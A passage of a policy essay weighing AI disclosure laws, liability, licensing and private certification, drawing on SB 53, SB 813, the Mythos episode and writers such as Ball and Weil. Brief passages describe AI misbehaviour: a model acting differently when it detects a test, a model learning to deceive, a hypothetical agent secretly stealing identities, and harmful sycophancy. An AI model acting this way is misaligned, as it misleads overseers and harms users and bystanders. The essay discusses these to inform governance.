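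A more recent American dispute concerns disclosure required by law rather than voluntary disclosure. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under SB 53, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the company had assigned no tiers to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had tested the models under its separate Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not assess loss of control. If the Midas Project is right, even a legal duty did not get OpenAI to assign the risk tiers it had promised.

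### The America First Policy Institute's argument

In *AI Transparency*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, Burtell and Mahmood (2026) argue that a disclosure law would help markets work. They don't want the government to decide what values a model should have, but they think customers deserve to know what the developer has decided. They propose that Congress require the largest developers to publish model specifications, and require frontier developers to publish safety plans, test methods and results, and critical security incidents. They also want Congress to protect whistleblowers and possibly give them a share of any penalties.

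If the law required disclosure, customers who disliked a developer's choices could switch to a competitor. People harmed by a model could compare the developer's precautions with those of the rest of the industry when they sued. In both cases, someone other than a regulator would judge the disclosed facts.

As evidence that the market had not revealed such information, Burtell and Mahmood cited cases in which the public learned it through a leak and a lawsuit. In 2025 a whistleblower leaked Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which allowed romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages only after reporters asked about them. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, lawyers found that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. According to the lawsuit, the company did nothing in response. Parents would want to know such things before choosing a product,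 but neither company had volunteered them.

Another of Burtell and Mahmood's examples gives some support to the opposing view, that the market can expose problems by itself. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of America's founders as Black women. Google apologized and replaced the image generator within three weeks, without any disclosure law. Burtell and Mahmood reply that people noticed only because the historical errors were so obvious. A slant in how a chatbot discusses taxes or abortion would be much harder to see.

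The argument about political values is also stronger in theory than its proponents say. Unravelling, in which developers disclose because buyers assume the worst about silence, works when every buyer agrees on what is better, such as a score of 90 over a score of 60. Conservative and progressive customers disagree about which way a chatbot should lean, so they share no "worst" answer to assume when a developer is silent. Competition could therefore leave developers' choices about political values hidden even if disclosure were free and easy to verify.

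Burtell and Mahmood exaggerate, however, when they claim that most companies publish nothing about how their models should behave. On average, the 13 companies in the transparency index met two-thirds of the indicators on this subject, though a company could meet those indicators with much less than a full specification. A larger weakness is that the argument relies on customers who care how a model behaves. A parent may leave a company whose chatbot flirts with children, but may have no personal reason to leave one whose model could help a stranger make a weapon.

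### Could customers and reviewers get the information by contract?

Opponents of a mandate can answer that publication is only one way to inform a market. Most car buyers don't understand brakes, but they can read a review by someone who does. Large customers can refuse to buy a model until they have seen its safety tests, and a developer can pay a respected firm to inspect its work and certify the result. People who need the information would get it without the developer having to show it to rivals or attackers.

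*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives several examples of this kind of pressure. After security problems damaged confidence in Zoom, the company hired outside firms to examine its systems and then strengthened its encryption. Walmart and Apple impose quality and labor standards on their suppliers, and the US military does the same through its purchasing rules. The paper presents audits as a compromise between secrecy and full publication, since an auditor can examine confidential material and report only its conclusions. In the three-firm example, an audit would reduce the cost of 20 and might persuade the middle firm to disclose.

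A contract can even replace information. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses whatever the amount. Grossman's 1981 paper dealt with warranties for a similar reason. A seller who knows that a product is sound can promise compensation cheaply, so buyers can learn something about the product from the promise. This works well for a copyright claim or a data leak, but in a catastrophe the promise is worth no more than the company's assets and insurance.

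Public scoring by private reviewers also appears to have persuaded some companies to reveal more without a law. Wan and colleagues noted that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies described their security measures, partly because the researchers had asked.

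But outside the largest contracts, buyers have less power than this argument assumes. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that organizations that can't see how a developer trained its model must judge it by its documentation and observed performance, then rely on their own testing and monitoring. A buyer can learn a lot this way about errors in its own work, but it is less likely to discover that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, or that thieves have copied the weights.

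Information that a customer obtains by contract may also be confidential. In that case, other customers, the public and legislators don't see it, and each new buyer has to ask again. Tomei and colleagues, one of whom worked at the free-market Mercatus Center, concluded that auditors, purchasers, insurers and investors all need accurate information in a standard form. They did not claim that markets alone could protect society. Under their approach, industry bodies could write the standard without a mandate, but companies would still have to agree to use it. Of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues approached, 16 supplied no report for the index, and one of those said its team was too busy.

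## Why do they say governments must see before they regulate?

Legislators, like customers, have to judge a technology whose makers know far more about it than they do. Market-oriented analysts usually treat government's ignorance of an industry as a reason to leave it alone. When the possible harm is catastrophic, some add that government should require developers to disclose what they know before it writes any stricter rules.

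In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that many of the legislators and regulators who would write the rules are generalists with little expertise in AI and little time to acquire it.

A rule written in ignorance can do lasting damage. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) cite a 1992 federal law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They also think overregulation of nuclear power has probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives through air pollution from other fuels. Such mistakes are hard to undo, partly because Congress passes so few laws, with only 27 bills enacted in 2023.

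Disclosure could help legislators decide whether stricter rules are needed. The case for such rules gets weaker if developers' tests keep finding nothing alarming. If the tests do find a danger, legislators can target it and leave the rest of the industry alone.

### What the information is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new kind of model is dangerous, and that it would do $40 billion of damage if it is. A strict rule would prevent all the damage but would cost $10 billion in compliance and lost products whether or not the model was dangerous. A government that knows nothing more should not impose the rule, because its expected loss without the rule is 20 percent of $40 billion, or $8 billion, less than the certain $10 billion.

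If the government could first learn whether the danger was real, it would impose the rule only when it was, and the expected cost would fall to 20 percent of $10 billion, or $2 billion. More realistically, a report might reveal only half of real dangers. The government would then have a 10 percent chance of seeing the danger and paying $10 billion for the rule, and a 10 percent chance of missing it and losing $40 billion, for an expected cost of $5 billion.

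Timing matters too. If half of the damage happens before even a perfect report arrives, a dangerous model does $20 billion in damage by then, and the rule that prevents the rest costs another $10 billion. The expected cost is 20 percent of $30 billion, or $6 billion.

| What the government learns | Expected cost | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $8 billion | None |
| Everything, before any damage | $2 billion | $6 billion |
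| Half of real dangers, before any damage | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| Everything, after half of the damage | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| Half of real dangers, after half of the damage | $7 billion | $1 billion |

Even the worst report in the table is worth far more than it would cost to write. But waiting isn't always better in this example. If the chance of danger were 40 percent, waiting for the late but perfect report would cost $12 billion on average, while imposing the rule immediately would cost $10 billion. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is that likely can logically reject "disclosure first."

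The government could also impose the rule now and repeal it if the report found no danger. Suppose half of the rule's cost falls before the report arrives. With the original 20 percent chance of danger, this plan costs $6 billion on average, the same as waiting for the late report. If officials keep the rule even when the report finds no danger, the cost goes back up to $10 billion, so the case for waiting depends heavily on the claim that rules are hard to repeal.

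### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for covering companies

Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan published a paper with the Carnegie Endowment on July 7, 2025, the same day Anthropic released its transparency plan. They wrote that "arguably the chief task, at least for now" of frontier AI regulation is to help society reduce its uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. Most of the paper concerns a narrower question that follows from this, namely what should bring a developer under the law.

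One option is to regulate models according to some property, usually the computing power used to train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this measure was already failing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computation on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Training computation is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed training run from a saved copy, and states could disagree about whether the extra computation counts.

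Legislators could instead regulate how people use AI. The paper's example is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. Read literally, it might have covered an employer who advertised a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Rules on use would also address some dangers too late. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can do little to detect or fix that.

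Ball and Ramakrishnan preferred to cover companies. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compared AI developers to banks, which can become unsafe overnight, unlike a drug that has already left the factory. A law that covers the company can also deal with risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing a secret training method. The threshold would exempt small firms. The billion-dollar figure was only an illustration, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted that legislators might choose another number or count only spending on computing power.

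They also considered regulating a developer once its model shows a dangerous property, but warned that this would create "quite perverse incentives" for developers to avoid investigating their models, because a company that never looked for the danger would never come under the law. A spending trigger avoids this problem because it applies whatever a company's tests find.

This only partly solves the problem. If developers expect disclosing a danger to lead to stricter rules, they still have a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that developers might regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found, along with the tests they had used to look for them. Officials would at least notice if a company had stopped testing.

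The paper supports disclosure cautiously. Its authors called meaningful transparency requirements "prudent and warranted" and treated them as the minimum. They also described stronger options, from mandatory risk officers to oversight like that of nuclear plants, but took no position on them, partly because they might disagree among themselves.

A developer might split its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that banking and labor law already have tests for companies under common control. A harder problem is that dangerous capabilities might spread to cheap models made by firms that spend far less than $1 billion. They admitted that they had no very good answer to this. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work, so they recommended heavy investment in making critical infrastructure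 harder to attack.

### The California working group

The experts whom Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 reached a similar conclusion, though they were not a market-oriented group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) began with what an international scientific panel had called the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for better evidence, they may be unprepared when the danger arrives. The group therefore favored policies that generate evidence, including published safety information, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reports. It argued that information about developers' safety practices would help officials decide whether they needed to do more.

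Bommasani and colleagues accepted more kinds of evidence than Ball does when he says that democratic government should be reactive. They included simulations, scientific reasoning and comparisons with other industries, and noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the harm. They were also less willing to rely on what companies publish. Tobacco companies paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed those harms. The group concluded that someone independent has to check a developer's claims.

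The group found that evidence of some severe risks had grown even since its March 2025 draft, and it based this partly on what developers had published about their own models. OpenAI, for example, had voluntarily reported in April that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But when reporting is voluntary, legislators learn most about the companies that are already the most open, which is a good reason to make the others publish too.

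The group was open to the kind of threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned about. It suggested that a law against misuse might cover models based on their scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. It noted, however, that nobody knows a model's scores until after training, so a developer could not tell in advance whether the law would apply.

### Evidence that arrives too late

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to demanding too much proof before government acts. They note that calls for evidence-based policy helped delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They still think the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks, but they object to using a lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing else in the meantime.

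One reply is to require information earlier. SB 53 requires confidential summaries about models in internal use, and these can reach officials before a release. In the invented example, earlier reports could raise the value of perfect information from $2 billion to as much as $6 billion, but they would be worth nothing if all the damage came in one event before anyone noticed the danger.

Legislators can also be slow to act on a report that arrives in time. Market-oriented analysts who stress that legislative inertia makes bad laws hard to repeal seldom dwell on the fact that it also makes good laws hard to pass. Winter and Bullock suggest that Congress pass rules now that would take effect only after a specified event. That would save time, but Congress would have to know in advance which event to specify. If the event were a developer's discovery of a dangerous capability, the rule would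 again give developers a reason not to look for one.

### Who would read the reports?

An agency can't learn from documents unless its staff understand them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency's mandatory incident reporting program would cost billions of dollars over ten years. There should be far fewer AI incident reports, since the laws cover few companies, but people who can interpret them are scarce. Winter and Bullock note that AI companies can pay many times a government salary, and that American government hiring procedures are slow and outdated.

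Publication is a partial remedy, because it lets academics, journalists and rival companies read the documents for free. The California group recommended starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, so that trivial reports would not bury the important ones.

Winter and Bullock's case for disclosure is part of a broader strategy they call radical optionality, in which government avoids overregulating AI now but builds the capacity to regulate it competently later, if that proves necessary. They assume AI might bring changes as large as those of the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that a capable agency takes years to build. An agency that starts collecting reports now would learn how to analyze and protect them before an emergency. Besides disclosure and whistleblower laws, they want independent audits, better security against theft, and more money and staff for CAISI,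 the federal office that evaluates AI models. They say its British counterpart has roughly ten times as much funding.

Winter and Bullock expect their proposal to place little burden on developers. They estimate that a federal reporting rule, proposed under President Biden and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and this part of the proposal is hard to reconcile with market-oriented principles. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money and effort, because they think even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify a program. The same reasoning would justify almost any program with some chance of success, though their narrower case for hiring experts before a crisis doesn't depend on it.

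### How the Mythos announcement changed federal policy

In the example, information has value only if it changes what government does. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit software security flaws. *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Prairie Public, 2026) describes how the announcement alarmed Washington and helped move the White House, which had opposed most AI regulation, towards some safety measures. *Anthropic’s Mythos throws White House AI strategy into ‘chaos’* (Gokmen, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account that Vice President JD Vance raised his concerns with the heads of the leading AI companies after a briefing, and that officials asked Anthropic to pause wider access to the model.

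On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported that many companies had preferred a shorter review. The final order is voluntary and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

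This is good evidence that a developer's disclosure can change a government decision, but weaker evidence for a disclosure law. News accounts credit Anthropic's own announcement and the White House briefing, not a document that SB 53 required. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that officials were already working on AI policy and that Mythos led them to speed up. A company in Anthropic's position may also have its own reasons to publicize a danger. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to capture regulators. A law that applied to every large developer would make officials less dependent on one company's account.

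### Disclosure as a first step towards control

Opponents of disclosure laws can read the same events as a warning. A month before the order, the administration was considering a government review of every new frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. The final order lets federal agencies help choose which partners get early access to a model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. He had reason to worry, because the Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models.

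Some people who first called for disclosure have since called for more than disclosure. In May 2026 Ball and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser who also advises Anthropic, called on Congress to mandate outside audits of developers' safety claims. On June 10, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, less than a year after the company published its transparency plan. Newsom unveiled recommendations for safety standards and shutdown powers about fourteen months after he signed SB 53.

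This doesn't prove that disclosure laws cause heavier regulation, since the models became much more capable over the same period. Ball had been open to audits since 2024. If new evidence persuaded these people, the process worked as its supporters had promised. But critics can fairly ask whether reassuring evidence would ever persuade an agency to give up its powers.

Winter and Bullock consider the objection to "giving the government a hammer", which is that officials who gain a new power may start to see problems that call for it. They reply that the power to collect information is hard to abuse, and that Congress and the White House can restrain an overzealous agency. They deliberately left broader emergency powers out of their proposal. But White House oversight offers little protection when the White House itself wants to act against a company.

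Government can also intervene without a disclosure law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reported that the company disabled both for all customers. Officials reportedly acted after Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic said the government believed it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but that other models already on the market posed the same risk. Ball called the order "baffling", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

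Less than three weeks later, the administration cleared both models after a cybersecurity review (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*). If officials had done the review first, customers might never have lost access.

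## Is disclosure the least restrictive rule available?

A government worried about dangerous AI models can require disclosure, leave injured people to sue, license models before release, write safety standards, or rely on private bodies to certify developers. Market-oriented analysts who support disclosure usually defend it as the least restrictive new rule on this list. The options are hard to compare because a rule that requires little of companies may still place a heavy burden on officials, courts or victims.

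### How the rules compare

Much of American law on accidental harm is common law, which judges develop case by case without a statute. Its main tool is the tort lawsuit, in which a person seeks compensation from whoever harmed them. Under a negligence standard, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful.

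| Rule | What officials must know in advance | Cost of a mistake | Burden on new firms | Ease of reversal | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Which firms to cover and what to ask them | Wasted paperwork, missed dangers, or details that help an attacker | Small if the law exempts them | Legislators can repeal the duty, but nobody can unpublish a secret | Before harm, but it stops nothing by itself |
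| Common-law liability | Nothing, though courts must later work out what happened | Unjust awards, and precedents that bind a whole industry | Legal fees and insurance | Later courts can change course, slowly | After harm, though fear of lawsuits acts earlier |
| Licensing | Whether each model is safe enough | A useful model that never appears, or a dangerous one with official approval | Heavy, since a firm can't sell while it waits | Hard once an agency and licensed firms depend on it | Before release |
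| Government standards | Which precautions suit every covered model | Every firm takes the same wrong precaution | Fixed costs that large firms absorb more easily | Officials must rewrite the rules | Before harm |
| Private certification | Which certifiers are competent | False reassurance, and lost claims if certified firms get legal protection | An audit fee, if certification is voluntary | Officials can drop a bad certifier | Before harm |

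Licensing and government standards work badly when officials understand a technology poorly. Liability requires the least understanding from them in advance. Disclosure requires a little more, but it can produce information before anyone gets hurt.

Ease of reversal is harder to judge. In an essay for the online magazine Big Think, Ball argues that agency regulation tends only to tighten, while judges can also loosen the common law. In the mid-twentieth century, American courts moved from negligence towards strict liability for mass-produced goods. Ball thinks this contributed to a near-collapse in parts of the liability insurance market, after which legislators, judges and legal scholars softened the doctrine. But they were still revising it in the 1990s, which is slow compared with AI development, where companies release new models every few months.

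In the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute, Ball (2025) called tort law "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to govern AI and added disclosure duties for the largest developers. Earlier in 2025, Ball had preferred private certification, with lawsuits only as a backup.

### Why Ball distrusted liability

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work?* (2025), Ball admitted that the fight over SB 1047 had left many people, including him, confused about liability. After studying the subject, he concluded that courts might soon hold AI developers liable without any new statute. Most software companies escape tort claims because their contracts disclaim responsibility and their products seldom cause physical harm, but no general law guarantees them that protection.

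He thought broad liability would be a mistake. On Hyperdimensional in spring 2025, he compared AI models to railroads, telephone networks, electricity and the internet. America largely shields their providers from lawsuits over what customers do, although a power company is still liable if its own badly maintained line damages a house.

His example was a struggling company that tells its AI sales agents to be more aggressive, and in a few conversations the agents defame competitors. The competitors could sue the company, the startup that built the agents, or the developer of the underlying model, and they would probably choose the developer because it has the most money. A jury would see the injured party in the courtroom but not the many people who benefit slightly from the model. If the developer lost, one judge's opinion could set policy for the whole industry without anyone having voted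 for it.

### What changed his view

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with GPT-4o, sued OpenAI for negligence and for selling a defective product. Ball wrote about the case in *For All Issues So Triable*, published in Hyperdimensional, which comes closest to explaining why he came to rely on the common law.

A main issue in the case was the model's sycophancy. Ball pointed out that the EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI law, SB 1047 and the then-pending SB 53 did not mention this danger. Legislators had meanwhile passed laws against AI manipulation of elections, though there were few real examples of it. He included his own writing in the criticism. He concluded that people who plan rules in advance often can't tell real risks from their own anxieties, whereas a court deals with a harm that somebody has already suffered. In his view,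 society will learn how to govern AI partly by deciding such cases.

This is a good argument for relying on lawsuits when the harms are small enough to learn from. It also exposes a weakness in disclosure laws, since SB 53 was on Ball's list. Legislators decide what companies must report, and they can ask only about dangers they have thought of.

Ball's draft statute partly fills this gap. It would require developers with at least 25 million monthly American users to publish a model specification, including their protections for children, if minors might foreseeably use their products. A separate test, based on research spending, would decide who had to publish a safety framework. Ball's example in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* is Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research but plans no public product until it reaches superintelligence. The company would have to publish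 a safety framework but not a model specification.

Ball described his new opinion of the common law as a "change of heart". He now expected it to work well for at least a few years, though it might eventually need profound changes. He stood by his earlier criticisms and still feared that unchecked lawsuits could crush the industry. His proposed rules for courts had also changed. Under the bill he helped draft in 2024, courts would presume that a person who misused a model was responsible for the harm. Under his 2025 draft, they would only consider who had controlled the system and how the developer had distributed it, with no presumption either way.

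He took some hope from the history of railroads. When trains began hitting livestock, courts in Northern states made neighboring landowners, not the railroad companies, responsible for building fences. Judges can evidently accommodate a new technology. But the landowners paid for the fences, so the precedent may encourage people who build AI more than those who expect it to harm them.

Ball also conceded that lawsuits take years, that the law differs between states, and that liability does little to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company. His draft leaves most harms to the courts and uses safety frameworks for catastrophic risk, where he thinks lawsuits work worst.

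### Scholars who put liability first

Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, ranks liability above both prescriptive rules and licensing. Legislators disagree about how dangerous AI is, and they would have to settle that before writing a rule in advance. Liability doesn't require them to agree, because a developer pays only for harm that occurs. It also makes developers consider people who aren't their customers and so can't protect themselves by switching to a competitor, and it rewards precautions that no regulator has thought of.

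Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, prefers strict liability because he expects courts to apply the negligence standard narrowly. If a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. An AI developer could likewise defend itself by showing that it had followed established safety practices, even if it should never have built the model.

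Suppose a developer could avoid $30 million of expected harm by taking a $10 million precaution that is not yet standard in the industry. Under a narrow negligence test, it could skip the precaution and owe no damages, but strict liability would lead it to take the precaution because it would otherwise expect to pay $30 million.

Ramakrishnan, Ball's coauthor on the Carnegie paper, defends negligence, partly because it better accounts for a developer's benefits to others. A model might earn its developer $50 million and give the public another $100 million of benefits for which the developer can't charge, but cause $60 million of harm even with reasonable care. Strict liability would make the model unprofitable, although releasing it would leave society $90 million better off. Under negligence, the developer could release it, and the victims would bear the $60 million.

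Weil also helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases that negligence law may not cover. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The user could not have foreseen this, and the victims may be unable to name a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the victims could hold the developer liable by showing that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

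Critics doubt that courts can handle AI liability well. Fathom, an organization that promotes private certification, points to the difficulty a juror would face in deciding whether an AI company acted reasonably ten years earlier. It argues that by then developers would probably learn little from the verdict about what precautions to take next. Kevin Frazier, who had also doubted SB 1047, worried that judges lacked technical expertise and that conflicting state rules would hurt small developers. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* does credit tort law with having adapted well to earlier technologies.

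Weil replied to Frazier that government's lack of expertise is a reason to prefer liability, since companies would choose the precautions themselves. This argument is strong for strict liability, where a court mainly has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was. It is weaker for negligence, because the court must still decide which precautions were reasonable.

### Existing law and nothing more

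Some market-oriented analysts would prefer no new AI laws. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, describes the demand for new statutes, rules and agencies as a reflex that new technologies have provoked since the printing press. Laws on fraud, negligence and computer crime already apply to AI developers. If the only aim were to restrict companies as little as possible, relying on those laws would be better than requiring disclosure.

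The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* replies directly to Ball. It argues that policymakers should target the point where a risk arises, because treating "AI" as a single thing lets almost any danger justify sweeping oversight. By that reasoning, a government worried about biological weapons might require companies that sell custom DNA to check what their customers order, instead of regulating AI developers.

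But existing law usually brings out information late, because a court can normally make a company hand over internal documents only after someone has been harmed and has sued. Even analysts who want narrowly targeted rules have a reason to want some disclosure first, to show what the rules should target, unless they think officials can learn enough from voluntary reports and government tests.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

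Ball's earlier alternative drew on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's idea of regulatory markets. The government would license several competing private bodies to certify AI developers, each under its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, victims could not sue the developer in tort over a customer's misuse of its models. Developers that did not want certification would face ordinary lawsuits, so if certifiers demanded too much, developers would return to the existing system.

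The protection did not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose model escaped during internal testing and harmed outsiders. Ball suggested that legislators might weaken or remove the protection for very large harms, such as those involving at least $500 million in property damage. The government could revoke the license of a certifier that ignored violations, and the certifier's clients would then lose their protection.

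Ball compared AI certifiers to the advisers on the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. Each listed company must hire one of several competing advisers, who confirms that it meets the rules and reports breaches to the exchange. Ball expected competing certifiers to update their standards faster than a government agency would and to specialize in different uses of AI.

The most obvious problem with this competition is that developers would choose their certifier, so a lax one might attract the most clients. The government could revoke a lax certifier's license, but only if officials noticed its low standards, and Ball doubted that officials could keep up with the technology. Certifiers would have more reason to be strict if they had to publish their tests or put up money that victims could claim.

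Certification also takes a legal claim away from bystanders who never agreed to the scheme, and gives them only the hope of a safer model in return. When Ball proposed in another essay that developers and their customers divide the risks by contract, a reader of Hyperdimensional raised a similar objection. The reader replied that a bystander has no contract with the developer and should not have to bear the loss when the developer was negligent. Weil's criticism of government standards also applies to certification, because a developer that has earned its protection has little reason to do more than the certifier requires.

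### What SB 813 enacted

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of SB 813, a California bill on independent assessment. Ball has been a policy fellow at Fathom (Big Think's *Dean Ball*), so he was not a neutral observer of the idea. Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The final law provides for private assessors but does not give developers the protection from lawsuits that Ball's plan offered.

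California's SB 813, as enacted (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. Each must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, but the law does not require the reports to include findings about particular companies.

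The law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a voluntary, flexible framework. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor assessed the system under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court could give the audit great weight or very little, so a developer can't know beforehand how much it will gain from being audited.

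An earlier version of the law would have created a state commission to write both minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the two tiers of standards. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as creating a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency.

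SB 813 will therefore be a poor test of Ball's original proposal, because if few developers volunteer, it may be because the state offered them too little. But victims keep all their legal claims, which removes the most serious objection to his plan.

### The Reason Foundation's case for a narrow law

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, gives SB 53 qualified support in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It considers the act a better first step than SB 1047 because developers can still experiment and legislators can base later rules on demonstrated risks. The act also calls for developers to consider existing national and international standards, so California does not have to invent its own.

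The Reason Foundation worries most about the act's computing threshold. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance often halves every 16 months. At that rate, if a model took 10^26 operations to train, a new model could match it four years later with an eighth as many, or about 1.25 × 10^25. The law would miss the new model while still covering the older, less efficient one. The yearly updates that California's technology department recommends will help only if legislators adopt them.

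The Reason Foundation also fears that companies will file reports that satisfy the law but contain little useful information. Its example is the regular summaries of internal risk assessments, which large developers must send the state even when nothing has changed. Their value depends on whether the Office of Emergency Services analyzes them and shares what it learns, so the libertarian organization is relying on a state agency to do its job well. It warns that if the reports become routine forms, legislators may adopt heavier rules.

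### Is the lightest rule strong enough?

A rule that restricts companies less is better only if it still achieves its purpose. American courts apply a similar test to some laws that compel speech.

If the purpose is to inform the public before a catastrophe, there is a good case that disclosure is the least restrictive rule that works. Lawsuits usually reveal information too late, voluntary certification covers only the companies that volunteer, and licensing gives officials a veto they don't need to get the information. If the purpose is to prevent the catastrophe, the case is much weaker, since a company can comply by disclosing a poor safety plan.

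Ball recognizes the problem. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he mocked the idea that the law has dealt with an engineered pandemic if people can sue the terrorist who caused it, and said that AI companies also have a responsibility to reduce such risks. His draft statute requires slightly more than description, because a framework must state the conditions under which the developer would stop training or deploying a model. But the developer chooses those conditions. If they are too weak, someone has to object, and customers, investors or legislators must have the power and time to make the company change them.

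### Disclosure and liability together

In principle, liability could make disclosure unnecessary, but only if victims can prove who caused the harm and the company can pay. A company that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would have reason to be careful even if nobody could see what it was doing. To deal with the limits of ordinary liability, Weil proposed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that tort law be changed so that people could sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters, which would put pressure on developers before a full catastrophe.

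Disclosure can't replace liability either, because a safety report doesn't compensate a stranger harmed by the developer's model. The two rules work better together, since disclosure gives outsiders a chance to spot a danger early and liability gives companies a reason to fix dangers that nobody thought to ask about. Weil himself suggests that federal legislation could coordinate liability with disclosure duties. Ball, who trusts juries less than Weil does, also combines the two in his draft.

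They also work against each other in one respect. Ramakrishnan argues in The ALI Adviser that tort law will largely govern frontier AI until governments adopt stronger regulation. Whatever developers publish in the meantime may therefore end up in court. The National Law Review predicts that plaintiffs in the consolidated ChatGPT lawsuits will seek model cards and internal safety evaluations. In his spring 2025 essay, Ball described how a lawyer could use a developer's own risk plan to show that it knew about a danger and released the model anyway. Under voluntary disclosure, a company can avoid this by writing no plan. A legal duty to publish removes that option, though the company's lawyers would still have reason to keep the plan vague.

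## Why do some free-market analysts still reject mandatory disclosure?

Even if mandatory disclosure is the mildest new rule available, some free-market analysts would rather not have it, or would accept it only from Congress. They object that reporting costs protect big companies from competition, that standard paperwork doesn't show which developers are dangerous, and that the government has no right to make companies write it.

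### How far the opposition goes

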